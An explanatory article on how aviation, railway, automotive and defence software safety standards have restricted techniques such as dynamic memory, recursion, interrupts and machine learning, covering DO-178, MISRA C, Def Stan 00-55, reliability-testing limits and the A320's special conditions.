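# What happens when safety standards ban the techniques a new technology depends on

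## How safety certification works and how a standard can forbid a technique

In safety certification, a public authority formally finds that a product, such as an airliner or a railway signalling system, meets the safety rules that apply to it. The maker may not put the product into service without that finding. When computers began to take over safety functions, engineers wrote separate standards for software, the first of them for aircraft in 1982. Some of these standards have excluded or discouraged particular techniques, or have called for evidence that a technique cannot supply. Later products needed several of those techniques, including memory that a program claims while it runs, processors with unpredictable timing, and machine learning. Governments that now write rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) could run into the same problem. Many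 of the older restrictions were weaker than the outright bans they are often described as, or were of another kind, and telling them apart requires knowing who writes which rules.

### Who makes the law and who writes the standard

The US Congress authorizes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to make aviation safety regulations, which have the force of law. One of these, section 25.1309, covers nearly all the equipment on a large airplane. It requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", and no single failure may cause a catastrophe. The section names no programming language or algorithm. When the FAA (2024) revised it, the agency moved a paragraph about analysis and testing from the rule to guidance because it regards the section as a performance-based rule, which sets the required result but leaves the method open.

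US certification rules require a manufacturer to show that it complies with every applicable requirement and to tell the FAA how it has shown this. A method that a regulator accepts for showing compliance is called a means of compliance, and industry usually writes it. For aircraft software, the document is DO-178. RTCA, a private US standards organisation, publishes it, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the equivalent text as ED-12. Neither body can make law. The current edition, DO-178C, dates from December 2011.

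DO-178C acquired its authority when regulators accepted it. The FAA's circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises the standard as "an acceptable means, but not the only means". The circular is not mandatory, but an applicant who chooses its method must follow it in all applicable respects. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also allows alternative methods. Under its *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), an alternative must ensure an equivalent level of software safety, and the agency must approve it for the product in question.

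A company that uses DO-178 starts from a method the authority has already accepted, while a company with a different method has to argue that it is equivalent and may fail to convince the authority. This advantage helps explain why using the standard became normal even though it is voluntary. Holloway, of NASA, observed in *Making the Implicit Explicit* that compliance with the previous edition, DO-178B, was for about two decades the primary way to get software approved for commercial airplanes.

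Regulators also issue documents that rank below the accepted standard. EASA's *Software Aspects of Certification* (2013), a proposed memorandum, disclaims any legal obligation but sets out objectives with which applicants "should comply". EASA applies the memorandum to a particular aircraft through a certification review item, which records how that project will settle a certification question. (The FAA's equivalent is an issue paper.) So an engineer who complains that "the rules" forbid something may mean a regulation, an industry standard, a memorandum or a line in one project's file, and each has a different remedy.

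European railways have a longer chain. The European Parliament and the Council adopted a directive on rail interoperability in 2016, and under it the European Commission makes detailed regulations, including one on signalling. That regulation makes some technical documents legally binding. The EU Agency for Railways (ERA) lists them in *CCS TSI Appendix A* under the heading "mandatory specifications". Other standards come from CEN and Cenelec, the European standards bodies, which draft them at the Commission's request. The Commission checks each text against the directive and publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a product built to the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. The Commission concluded that one standard, EN 50641:2020, met the directive's requirements only in relation to a single clause of the underlying regulation, and it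 published the reference with restrictions. The agency does not own the standards (ERA, 2023), and readers generally have to buy them, which probably helps second-hand versions of their wording to spread.

### Assurance levels

An assurance level is a grade that sets how much evidence a component needs, according to how bad its failure would be. A flight-control computer, for example, needs more evidence than a reading light. In aviation the grades run from A, the strictest, to E. The table combines the severity classes and probabilities in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular on section 25.1309, with the software levels in *DO-178C demystified*, a briefing from LDRA, which sells software-testing tools.

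| Worst effect of a failure | Allowed average frequency | Software level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually loss of the airplane | about 1 in a billion flight hours, or less | A |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 1 in 10 million, or less | B |
| Major: significant loss of safety margin | about 1 in 100,000, or less | C |
| Minor: slight loss of safety margin | about 1 in 1,000, or less | D |
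| No safety effect | no limit | E |

Software that moves an airliner's control surfaces is level A if a wrong command could bring the airplane down, and its developer must satisfy every objective that DO-178C attaches to that level. For example, when a decision in the code depends on several conditions, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. LDRA notes that for a decision with six conditions, this takes seven well-chosen tests out of 64 possible combinations. Passenger entertainment software that cannot disturb anything else is level E and has to meet almost none of these requirements.

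Railways and general industry use the safety integrity level, or SIL, which runs from 4 (strictest) to 1. A railway interlocking, which prevents a signaller from setting conflicting routes for two trains, is a typical SIL 4 system. A safety function that runs continuously at SIL 4 must average less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours.

The failure frequencies apply to functions and systems. For the software inside them, the grade determines how much work the developer must do and document. Neither grade means that anyone has confirmed by measurement that the software fails that rarely.

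### Why testing is not enough

According to the historical appendix of the FAA circular, the billion-hour figure came from British officials who certified Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems, which gave a limit of one per ten million hours for that kind of accident. They then assumed that an airplane has no more than a hundred possible catastrophic system failures and divided the limit equally among them, which left one per billion hours for each. The FAA treats the number as an aid to judgement and warns that it is not a goal for accident rates. The values have not changed since, because service experience with the method has been acceptable.

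Showing by testing that software meets such a figure would take about 342,000 years with one copy running day and night. If a program fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). A tester who has seen no failures and wants 95% confidence that λ is below one in a billion must continue until that chance drops to 5%, which takes about 3/λ, or three billion hours. Railway software at SIL 4 would need a tenth of that time.

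In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. Software that just meets this target has a mean time to failure of 10/−ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) hours, or about ten billion hours. Testing n copies at once divides the expected wait for the first failure by n, so the wait is 1,141,550 years with one copy, 114,155 with ten, and 114 with ten thousand. For a target of one failure in a billion hours, each wait is a tenth as long, or 114,155 years for one copy. A single observed failure is also a very poor basis for a statistical estimate, so a proper test would take even longer.

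Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, also examined shortcuts, such as fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. They fitted a curve to data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six repairs. On that curve, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

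Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the software and take a majority vote of their outputs. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, a system that runs once a second has about a one-in-100-million chance of failing in an hour. If the failures are not independent, the chance could be as high as about one in a hundred. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Finding no joint failures in such an experiment would not prove independence, because joint failures that matter at this level of reliability are too rare to show up in any feasible test.

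Butler and Finelli acknowledge one limit to their argument. A system that receives one input a day, and that testers can exercise ten times a second, would need only 1.32 years of testing. Flight controls take ten or more inputs every second, so they cannot be tested faster in this way. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, and that a developer who merely follows a standard in such a case may miss a chance to reduce risk. But Ashmore also thought quantification unlikely to be practical in every case, and therefore unlikely to become an explicit objective in standards. They disagree about how widely quantification can be used. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, called the levels that can be scientifically justified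 "relatively modest", and none of them offers a way to test a flight-control program to one in a billion.

Regulators therefore look at how engineers built the software as well as at how it performs. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible or impractical, and lets applicants use "development assurance" instead. This is planned work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation, with more rigour where failure would be worse. But Butler and Finelli pointed out that experiments cannot establish that a design method produces software this reliable either, so the case for the method rests on engineering judgement and the service record.

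Safety standards restrict programming techniques because testing alone cannot establish that a system is safe enough. The reviewer also has to be able to follow how the software is constructed, so a technique that makes this difficult becomes a certification problem even if it works.

### Memory, timing and trained networks

Dynamic memory is memory that a program requests and releases while running, rather than memory fixed beforehand. It is convenient, and most desktop software depends on it. But a request can fail because no memory is left, or because earlier requests have split the free memory into pieces that are each too small. The time needed to find a free piece can also vary.

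Recursion, in which a function calls itself, raises a related concern. Each unfinished call takes up more of a memory area called the stack. If the number of nested calls depends on the input, the developer may not be able to predict how much stack the program needs, and an overflow can corrupt other data. In 2013, EASA still listed stack overflows among the subjects on which DO-178C gave too little guidance.

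In both cases, reviewers want determinism in output and in timing. A program has deterministic output if the same input, from the same starting state, always gives the same result. It has deterministic timing if it always finishes within a known limit. Engineers call the longest possible run time the worst-case execution time, and LDRA describes finding an upper bound on it for each task as an objective of DO-178C. Timing depends on the hardware as much as the code. On some processor designs nobody can guarantee a bound, as Kästner (2015) conceded to a mailing list of safety engineers in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*. Kästner advised choosing a predictable processor rather than falling back on statistics.

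A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the result through a fixed function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are good enough. The main difference from ordinary software is that nobody writes the weights by hand.

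Once training stops and the developer fixes the weights, a neural network is a fixed formula. For example, a unit with weights 0.8 and −0.5 and constant 0.1, given the inputs 1.0 and 0.4, always computes 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7. A network with five inputs, two layers of fifty units and five outputs does 250 + 2,500 + 250 = 3,000 multiplications whatever the input, so its timing on a predictable processor is easy to bound, arguably easier than that of a hand-written program whose loops depend on the data. It also needs no dynamic memory or recursion.

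Machine learning and nondeterminism are separate properties, so a rule against one is not a rule against the other. Trained systems can be nondeterministic. A chatbot usually picks each word by a weighted random draw, parallel processors may add numbers in a varying order, which changes the rounding, and a system that keeps learning in service will change its answers over time. But a developer can switch off each of these and still have a trained network. Hand-written software can also be nondeterministic, for example when two processor cores compete for the same memory and one has to wait.

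### Four ways to stop a technique

The plainest way to forbid a technique is to prohibit it by name in a rule or coding standard. For example, a company's coding standard might include the line "no recursion." People often cite DO-178B as another example, but it mentions recursion only as something a developer's own design standards might exclude.

An adverse recommendation discourages a technique without banning it. For example, IEC 61508, the general industrial safety standard, marks one use of artificial intelligence "not recommended". A developer may still use the technique but must record a justification and get an assessor to accept it. How much this differs from a ban depends a good deal on the assessor.

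The third obstacle, an unmeetable evidence requirement, is harder to spot because no text names the technique. The standard requires evidence that the technique cannot supply in any useful form. DO-178C, for instance, requires developers to trace each requirement down to the code and back, and to measure how much of the code their tests have exercised. A neural network's code is a few short loops of multiplication and addition, so a handful of tests will exercise all of it. The developer can report full coverage but learn almost nothing about how the network behaves, because its behaviour depends on the weights, and no individual weight traces to a requirement. This is as much a problem for a perfectly deterministic network as for a random one.

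A frozen-version requirement is a condition that approved software must not change without a new approval. In aviation, the FAA expects a developer who modifies approved software to analyse the impact of the change and repeat whatever verification that analysis calls for. For a program that changes once a year this is a bearable cost. For a system meant to learn continuously in service it is close to prohibition, while a network with fixed weights passes untouched. (The US medical-device regulator, the FDA, now authorises some planned changes in advance.)

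These obstacles call for different answers, and engineers and regulators have used six:

- Restricted subset: the developer uses only a limited form of the technique, such as claiming all memory at start-up and none afterwards.
- Special condition or issue paper: the authority writes a rule for one novel design, or records how one project will settle the question.
- Exemption: the authority releases a maker from a rule, usually with limits attached.
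- Runtime monitor: a simpler, conventionally assured component checks or overrides the complex one during operation.
- Lower assurance level: the designer keeps the technique to functions whose failure would do less harm.
- New guidance: the authority or a standards body works out what evidence would suit the technique.

US aviation law explicitly allows some of this flexibility. Under the eCFR, the FAA prescribes special conditions when its standards do not fit a "novel or unusual design feature", and it may certify a product that does not meet a requirement if other factors provide an equivalent level of safety.

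The time it takes for a project-by-project answer to become a general one varies widely. EASA's 2011 software memorandum had a section on object-oriented programming, a style that bundles data with the code that acts on it. In 2013, EASA proposed dropping the section because a supplement to DO-178C now covered the subject. The FAA says manufacturers of airplanes with electronic flight controls had been meeting certain criteria under special conditions since the early 1980s, but it did not write those criteria into its general rules until August 2024.

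## The 1980s and 1990s: the first software standards and their exclusions

Engineers who say that aviation bans dynamic memory often cite DO-178B, the 1992 edition of the aircraft software standard. They rely on an example within one sentence. Graves quotes it in *Dynamic Memory Allocation*: a developer's design standards should include constraints, "for example, exclusion of recursion, dynamic objects, data aliases, and compacted expressions". Dynamic objects are pieces of data that a program creates in dynamic memory. An alias is a second name for the same memory location, and a compacted expression packs several operations into one.

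Since developers write these design standards themselves, the sentence does not ban dynamic objects. A developer could allow them under stated conditions and still comply. In practice, people treated the examples as more binding than that. Even Graves, who argues that dynamic memory can be acceptable with the right provisions, counts the sentence among the standard's "strictures".

Fear of the reviewer probably explains much of this. Wichmann, in *High Integrity Ada*, a paper from the mid-1990s on the Ada programming language, warned that a certification body unhappy about one language feature could demand very expensive extra checks or even a major reworking. A company with a delivery date could avoid that risk by copying DO-178B's examples into its own design standards. (DO-332, a later supplement, sets out what a developer who does use dynamic memory has to show.)

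The British Ministry of Defence's draft Defence Standard 00-55, on safety-critical software in military equipment, came much closer to a ban. Sean Matthews, of Edinburgh University's artificial intelligence department, saw the draft in June 1989 and typed out its main points from memory the next day for a mailing list on computer hazards. According to this account, in RISKS Forum's *RISKS-FORUM Digest Thursday 6 July 1989 Volume 9 : Issue 1* (1989), the draft ruled out dynamic memory, assembly language, optimising compilers, multiprocessing (using more than one processor), and all interrupts except a regular clock signal. Developers would also have had to specify all code formally, in a notation with an exact mathematical meaning, and check it mathematically.

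An interrupt is a signal that makes a processor pause its current work to handle something urgent. Without interrupts, a program has to poll, or check each device in turn to see whether it needs attention. Polling makes the order of events easier for a reviewer to predict, but Matthews thought it impractical for embedded systems and wrote that nobody would build a fly-by-wire aircraft under such restrictions. Matthews also pointed out that proof methods for distributed systems already existed.

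The ministry revised the draft before issuing the standard in 1991, so Matthews's list is poor evidence of the final wording. But the issued standard kept the draft's central demand, making formal methods mandatory (Bradley, 1993, *Requirements for Defence Standard 00–55*).

The car industry produced the plainest exclusion. The Motor Industry Software Reliability Association, a consortium of British automotive companies, published MISRA C in 1998 to define a safer subset of the C programming language, and revised it in 2004. Both editions prohibit dynamic memory. SciTools' *MISRA C 2004*, a rule list from a maker of code-checking tools, contains 122 required rules and 20 advisory ones. The rules against dynamic memory (rule 20.4) and recursion are both required. MISRA C has no legal force of its own, and a project can depart from a required rule if it documents the deviation.

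### What can go wrong on the heap

The heap is the area of memory from which a program allocates space while it runs. Escher Technologies' *Dynamic Memory Allocation in Critical Embedded Systems* describes four problems with using the heap in C and C++, the languages in which most critical embedded systems are written.

The first is exhaustion. The developer has to show that the heap will never run out when a critical function needs memory. This is harder if the program fails to release memory, which is called a leak. A program that leaks 100 bytes a second and has 10 million bytes to spare will fail after about 28 hours, so a test that runs for a working day will not reveal the problem.

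Releasing memory too early is also dangerous. Part of the program may still hold the address of the released block and use it after the block has been filled with other data. The program then reads a wrong value or overwrites another function's data, perhaps long after the original mistake.

Even when memory is plentiful, the time needed to find a free piece varies. The developer may therefore be unable to state a useful upper limit on the running time of a control task that has to finish within, say, ten milliseconds.

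Fragmentation can cause a memory request to fail even when the heap has enough free memory in total. Suppose a 64-kilobyte (KB) heap holds eight 8 KB blocks, A to H, and the program then releases B, D, F and H.

| Position in the heap (KB) | 0–8 | 8–16 | 16–24 | 24–32 | 32–40 | 40–48 | 48–56 | 56–64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
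| After | A | free | C | free | E | free | G | free |

Half of the heap, 32 KB, is now free. A request for 12 KB still fails, because no single free piece is larger than 8 KB. The memory manager cannot move the remaining blocks together, because other parts of the program store their addresses. If the program had released E, F, G and H instead, the free 32 KB would be in one piece and the request would succeed.

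A program can free four of eight blocks in 70 ways. In only five of them are no two free blocks adjacent, and in those five the request for 12 KB fails. A tester who tried five of the 70 patterns at random would miss the problem about two times in three. A real heap may hold thousands of blocks of many sizes, and its layout depends on everything the program has done since it started, so testing can cover only a tiny share of the possible layouts.

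Languages such as Java and C# have garbage collectors, which find unused memory automatically and usually move the blocks still in use together. This largely prevents stale references and fragmentation but makes the timing worse. Escher Technologies found that even collectors designed for real-time use had to stop the whole program briefly.

### Start-up allocation, fixed pools and language subsets

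The simplest workaround is to allocate all memory while the system starts and none afterwards. If there is too little memory, the system fails at switch-on, when the operator can treat the failure like any other failed self-test. The heap cannot fragment because no memory is returned to it, and later functions never have to wait for a search for free memory.

American space engineers wrote this compromise into their own rules. A coding standard from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL, 2009) forbids dynamic memory allocation only after a task has initialised. A NASA handbook similarly restricts it to one-time events at start-up. *The Power of Ten*, a widely copied list of rules for safety-critical code, says the rule is common to most coding guidelines and gives the unpredictable behaviour of memory managers as the reason.

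Programs that need to create and discard data while they run can use fixed pools, in which the developer divides the memory beforehand into slots of set sizes. The 64 KB heap could become four slots of 12 KB and two of 8 KB. Four objects of up to 12 KB would then always fit, in whatever order the program creates and releases them. This wastes some space, because the heap now holds six blocks instead of eight, and an 8 KB object in a 12 KB slot leaves a third of the slot empty.

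Pools also let an engineer calculate how much memory a system needs to avoid running out. If it never needs more than 40 messages of 200 bytes and 10 tracking records of 1,000 bytes at once, it needs 8,000 + 10,000 = 18,000 bytes. The developer still has to justify the limits of 40 and 10. Graves recommends purpose-built memory managers like these over a single all-purpose one. Neither technique prevents stale references within a pool, because the program can still reassign a slot too early.

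A more thorough approach is to restrict the programming language itself. The US Department of Defense had sponsored Ada to replace the many languages its contractors used, and SPARK is a subset of Ada for the most critical applications. According to AdaCore, which sells Ada tools, SPARK excludes whatever a tool cannot verify, such as the unrestricted use of pointers (stored memory addresses) and of concurrent tasks. SPARK also adds annotations in which programmers state what each piece of code should do, and a tool can check the code against them without running it.

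An international committee decided against making a subset like SPARK an ISO standard. Wichmann gives several reasons. One subset could suit at most one level of integrity, and many applications need a few awkward low-level features in a small part of their code. The subset would also go out of date as better verification technology made more features safe to use.

The committee instead sorted language features by the analysis a project has to perform. A feature is "included" if it causes no essential difficulty for that analysis, "allowed" if its problems are known and extra checks can deal with them, and "excluded" if it is incompatible with the method. For example, a project that must prove its code mathematically has to exclude any feature that lacks a suitable mathematical model, but another project may be able to use it. ISO/IEC (2000) published the guide as an informative report, which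 imposes no requirements of its own.

Concurrency was one of the committee's hardest cases. An Ada program can run several tasks at once, which suits a machine that has to monitor many things. But two tasks may update the same data simultaneously, or each may wait forever for the other, and the same test may give a different result each time. Wichmann reported that certification bodies strongly supported tests that run the same way every time. The committee had not settled how to treat concurrency, though Wichmann thought one of Ada's two mechanisms for it might be acceptable even at the highest levels.

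The Ravenscar profile, named after the Yorkshire village where its designers met in 1997, made a limited form of concurrency analysable. All tasks exist from the start and never end, their priorities stay fixed, and they exchange data only through protected objects, which prevent simultaneous updates. Because the set of tasks is fixed, an engineer can calculate whether each will meet its deadlines.

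Suppose an urgent task runs every 10 milliseconds and takes at most 2, while a less urgent one runs every 50 milliseconds and takes at most 15. The urgent task can interrupt the other. If R is the longest the less urgent task can take to finish, including interruptions, then R = 15 + 2 × (R/10, rounded up). The solution is 19 milliseconds, which is within the 50 available. The task spends 15 of those on its own work and 4 waiting for two interruptions. If the program could create urgent tasks at will, the number of interruptions would have no limit and the calculation would be impossible.

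Both workarounds later became part of Ada itself. The Ada Rapporteur Group's *Ada Reference Manual (Ada 2022)* requires any compiler that supports the language's annex for high-integrity systems to offer the Ravenscar profile and a setting that forbids programs from using the standard method of allocating memory after start-up.

### The withdrawal and return of Defence Standard 00-55

The argument over Defence Standard 00-55 was mainly about formal methods and much less about dynamic memory. In April 1989, before the ministry released the draft, a member of Parliament asked whether the standard would make formal methods compulsory. The defence minister, Tim Sainsbury, replied that the consultation would settle how far they would be mandatory (Hansard, 1989). In an answer on 28 April, he said the ministry preferred international standards but had found no adequate one for safety-related software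 (Hansard, 1989).

Matthews supported formal specification, but called the draft "impossibly restrictive" and naive about what formal methods could then achieve. Matthews reported that this was the general opinion at Edinburgh, where many people worked on program verification, and feared that forcing formal methods on industry too soon might discredit them. Tierney's (1991) history of the dispute, *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56*, describes the standard as a forum for the fears and aspirations of British safety-software engineers.

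The ministry also began a companion standard, 00-56, on hazard analysis. According to *Safety Management* (1991), an article in the *Journal of Naval Engineering*, the companion was needed to put 00-55 in context. The first issue of 00-55, the Ministry of Defence's *Procurement of Safety Critical Software in Defence Equipment* (1991), covered only the development of software already designated safety-critical. It did not deal with the safety of the whole system, so somebody had to decide by other means which software was safety-critical.

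Industry remained hostile to the 1991 issue. Amey (2004) recalls in *Dear Sir, Yours faithfully* that company representatives at the launch queued up to say that the standard would not work and that nobody should even try it. He suspected that managers were taking advice from star programmers whose reputations rested on the existing methods.

At least one project followed the standard: SHOLIS, a ship-borne information system that works out whether a helicopter manoeuvre is safe for a given ship in the prevailing wind and sea. Its developers specified it in Z, a mathematical notation, wrote the code in SPARK and proved that the code matched the specification, although they did not prove that every calculation would end. Proof found more errors per hour of work than conventional unit testing. Amey reports no errors in sea trials or early service.

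The proofs could not cover requirements that Z cannot express, such as the customer's requirement that the system keep working while somebody removed and replaced circuit boards. Acceptance testing exposed problems with requirements of this kind. Amey worked for Praxis, which built SHOLIS, and so had an interest in the result. The project is good evidence that specialists could meet the standard at a reasonable cost, but weaker evidence about ordinary suppliers or the flight controls that worried Matthews.

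The second issue of 00-55, the Ministry of Defence's *Requirements for Safety Related Software in Defence Equipment*, replaced the first on 1 August 1997. On 29 April 2005 the ministry declared 00-55 obsolete and relied on 00-56, which had become goal-based, meaning that it set out what a supplier had to achieve but left the method open.

Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, in *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, explain how this worked under the 2007 issue of 00-56. The supplier had to produce a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe for a given use in a given environment. For software, the argument had to show that the safety requirements were right, that the software met them, that engineers could trace each requirement to the code, and that the code was free of basic errors such as writing past the end of a memory area. A supplier could in principle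 use dynamic memory, provided the argument dealt with exhaustion, fragmentation and its other problems.

The freedom left suppliers and officials with little guidance on what counted as a good enough argument. Menon and colleagues cite the Chinook Mark 3 helicopter, whose project team struggled to determine whether the engine-control and cockpit-display software was safe. The ministry therefore commissioned a guide, and a first version appeared in August 2009. It told managers how to judge a safety case and what to do about missing evidence. For instance, a supplier could justify leaving evidence out if obtaining it would cost far more than it was worth.

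Even so, Jolliffe (2014), in *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55*, wrote that useful guidance for suppliers had "proved elusive" after repeated attempts to provide it. The obsolete 00-55 was still among the most frequently downloaded defence standards. By January 2014 the ministry had decided to reissue it, citing its own need for clarity and consistency when buying safety-related software. The downloads do not show that the standard's rules worked, but the episode suggests that many suppliers, and the ministry itself, found an open-ended demand for evidence harder to handle than a specific list of requirements.

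### Evidence on coding rules and faults

If exclusions prevent faults, lines of code that break the rules should be faulty more often than other lines. Boogerd and Moonen (2008), in *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards*, tested this for MISRA C 2004 on about 91,000 lines of C from a device for receiving television on phones. The developers at NXP, a chip company, had not used a coding standard, so the code contained many violations. Boogerd and Moonen followed every violation through 214 versions and counted how many were on a line that a programmer later changed or deleted to fix a fault.

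Fault fixes had touched 17% of all lines, so a rule that picked lines at random would score 17%. The code violated 72 of the 141 rules, and only nine of these did significantly better than chance. Another 29 scored zero. Testing 72 rules at the usual 5% significance level could produce three or four apparent successes by luck, so some of the nine may be no better than chance.

An earlier study by Adams had estimated a 15% chance that a correction introduces a new fault. Using that figure, Boogerd and Moonen calculated that enforcing 61 of the 72 rules could have done more harm than good, and that complying with the whole standard might have made the software less reliable. Les Hatton, an early promoter of safer subsets of C, had already dismissed both editions of MISRA C as "too noisy to be of any real use".

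A larger follow-up, *Evaluating the Relation Between Coding Standard Violations and Faults* (Boogerd and Moonen, 2009), gave a similar overall result but identified different rules. It examined about 40 releases of a mature component for televisions. Ten of 88 rules predicted faulty lines, but only one of the ten, which requires programmers to declare each function's inputs and outputs before using it, had also done so in the first study. Three of the ten concerned conversions between types of number, which an architect on the project had independently linked to known faults. If the predictive rules differ this much between two projects at one company, a fixed list is unlikely to suit every industry. Boogerd and Moonen recommend starting with a small set and adding rules that predict faults in the project's own records.

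None of the violations of the dynamic-memory rule in either study was on a line that programmers changed to fix a fault. The first study found 44 violations, and chance alone would have put seven or eight of them on such lines. The second found 100. This is weaker evidence against the rule than it looks, because the method does not count fixes that only add code, and programmers usually fix a leak by adding a line that releases the memory. Fragmentation may appear only after a program has run for a long time, and it cannot be traced to any one request for memory. Neither product was a safety-critical system, in which a late response can be as harmful as a wrong one.

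MISRA's defenders also argue that counting faults misses part of the standard's purpose. Embedded Computing Design's *Developing a safe, secure system* compares MISRA C with CERT C, a security-focused coding standard that in some cases requires only that programmers be aware of a danger. A tool can check that a forbidden construct is absent, but not whether a programmer is aware of a danger. On MISRA's forum, one participant argued that a language subset helps only as part of a good development process, and a user named Mackenzie later asked for evidence that the standard had any value.

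The argument about checking applies well to dynamic memory. If a program allocates no memory after start-up, a reviewer can rule out fragmentation in service without examining test results, whether or not dynamic allocation would have caused it.

The best figures for the value of analysable code come from Amey. Programmers used SPARK and a precise tabular specification for the mission computer of the Lockheed C130J transport aircraft. Amey reports that the software had between a tenth and a hundredth of the errors in comparable flight-critical software and cost a quarter of the expected amount to develop. Most of the saving came from testing, because the programmers had already removed most errors and so rarely had to repeat the expensive tests that DO-178B requires at level A. These are a supplier's figures for one project, and they do not separate the effect of excluding language features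 from the effects of the specification and the team's skill.

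## 1988–2018: fly-by-wire, learning flight controls and computed collision avoidance

The Airbus A320 had been in service for more than a year when Matthews wrote in July 1989 that nobody would build a fly-by-wire aircraft under the draft Defence Standard 00-55. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to computers, which tell hydraulic actuators how to move the control surfaces. In one respect, the A320 may have been closer to the draft than Matthews expected. Its flight-control computers read their inputs at regular intervals and ran their tasks in a fixed order, and only the clock could interrupt them to switch tasks, according to *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft* (Briere, Favre and Traverse, 2001). This let engineers compare each task's longest possible run time with the time allotted to it.

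The airworthiness rules were a bigger obstacle than the software standard. They were written for airplanes on which rods and cables carried the pilot's commands, and several made little sense for the A320.

### Special conditions for the A320

The special conditions the FAA writes for a novel design must establish a level of safety equivalent to that of the ordinary rules. They become part of the model's certification basis, the list of requirements it has to meet, so they bind the manufacturer as a regulation would but apply to nobody else.

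The FAA publishes proposed special conditions, takes comments and answers them. *The Certification Challenge of the High Technology Aircraft of the 1990's*, a 1987 paper, counted about 25 special conditions for the A320. The FAA's final *Special Conditions* (1988) took effect on 15 December 1988, the day the agency planned to certify the airplane. Airbus had applied almost five years earlier.

A special condition can replace an existing rule, add to it or fill a gap. The A320 needed all of these.

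| Subject | Existing rule | Why it did not fit | What the FAA required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of normal electrical power | Referred to a period of at least five minutes | The flight controls need power continuously | Safe flight for 30 minutes in cloud, then in clear air for as long as the airplane can stay up |
| Lightning | Protected the fuel and the structure | A strike can upset a computer without damaging either | Lightning must not affect critical electronics |
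| Stability in pitch | Judged partly by how stick force changes with speed | The stick commands a manoeuvre, and computers hold the airplane steady | "Suitable" stability in all normal conditions, including turbulence |
| Stall speed | Measured by stalling the airplane | The computers normally prevent a stall | A new definition of stall speed, with adjusted safety margins |

The FAA mostly specified results and left the design to Airbus. Several commenters objected that the two pilots' sidesticks were not linked, so neither pilot could feel what the other was doing. The agency agreed that some coupling was highly desirable but concluded from research that the lack of it was "not, in itself, an unsafe design". It required an evaluation of the sidesticks but did not order Airbus to connect them.

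The FAA required the computers that controlled engines to lose control of thrust no more often than the older hydromechanical controls, which did so about once in 100,000 hours. Evidence could realistically show whether a computer met this standard. By the formula given earlier, about 300,000 hours without a failure would be enough for 95% confidence, and the agency accepted experience with similar units on other aircraft as part of the evidence.

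The A320 was the first airplane on which the agency systematically used pilots' ratings to judge handling after flight-control failures. The agency put the basic requirement in the special conditions and the test details in an issue paper, a less formal document, because a detailed condition would have allowed too little latitude in applying a new method.

Regulators used special conditions to certify the A320 without waiting for a general rule, but they were slow to turn those conditions into one. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2006) for the Airbus A380 again dealt with sidesticks, stability and the definition of dive speed, 18 years after the A320 was certified.

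### Dissimilar computers and a mechanical backup

One commenter wanted the FAA to require an independent mechanical backup for the whole control system. The FAA refused, pointing to fly-by-wire controls already working on military aircraft and the space shuttle, and on the flaps, spoilers and brakes of commercial aircraft. It also noted that the A320 had mechanical controls for the rudder and for trimming the horizontal stabiliser, a movable tail surface whose angle keeps the airplane balanced in pitch. The FAA did require that a total loss of the electronic controls be extremely improbable if it would prevent a safe landing.

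Airbus met this with five computers of two types. The two elevator and aileron computers came from Thomson-CSF and used one make of microprocessor, while the three spoiler and elevator computers came from SFENA and Aerospatiale and used a different make. The airplane could fly safely with only one computer working.

Each computer had two channels with different software. The command channel calculated an order for a control surface, and the monitoring channel checked it. If the channels disagreed by more than a set threshold for long enough, the computer disconnected itself and another took over. The airplane therefore carried four software packages, although according to Briere and colleagues one would functionally have been enough.

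The mechanical backup was possible because Airbus kept the airplane stable enough for a pilot to control without artificial stabilisation. A designer can reduce drag by making an airplane less stable and letting computers steady it, but Airbus calculated that it would gain little by reducing stability further.

Different computers do not necessarily fail independently, as Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 versions of one program had shown. But those versions all came from one specification, while the two types of Airbus computer had different functional specifications and different hardware. Airbus also did not use the second type to justify a lower software standard for the first.

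*Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, by Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, reports that the arrangement proved useful at least twice. On one A320 flight, the air conditioning failed and the heat disabled both elevator and aileron computers, because a batch had a component that did not meet the specified temperature range. On an A340 flight, a peculiar hardware fault temporarily disabled all three primary computers. In each case the other type of computer was still available. Both failures began in hardware, so they provide little evidence about whether different software packages would fail together.

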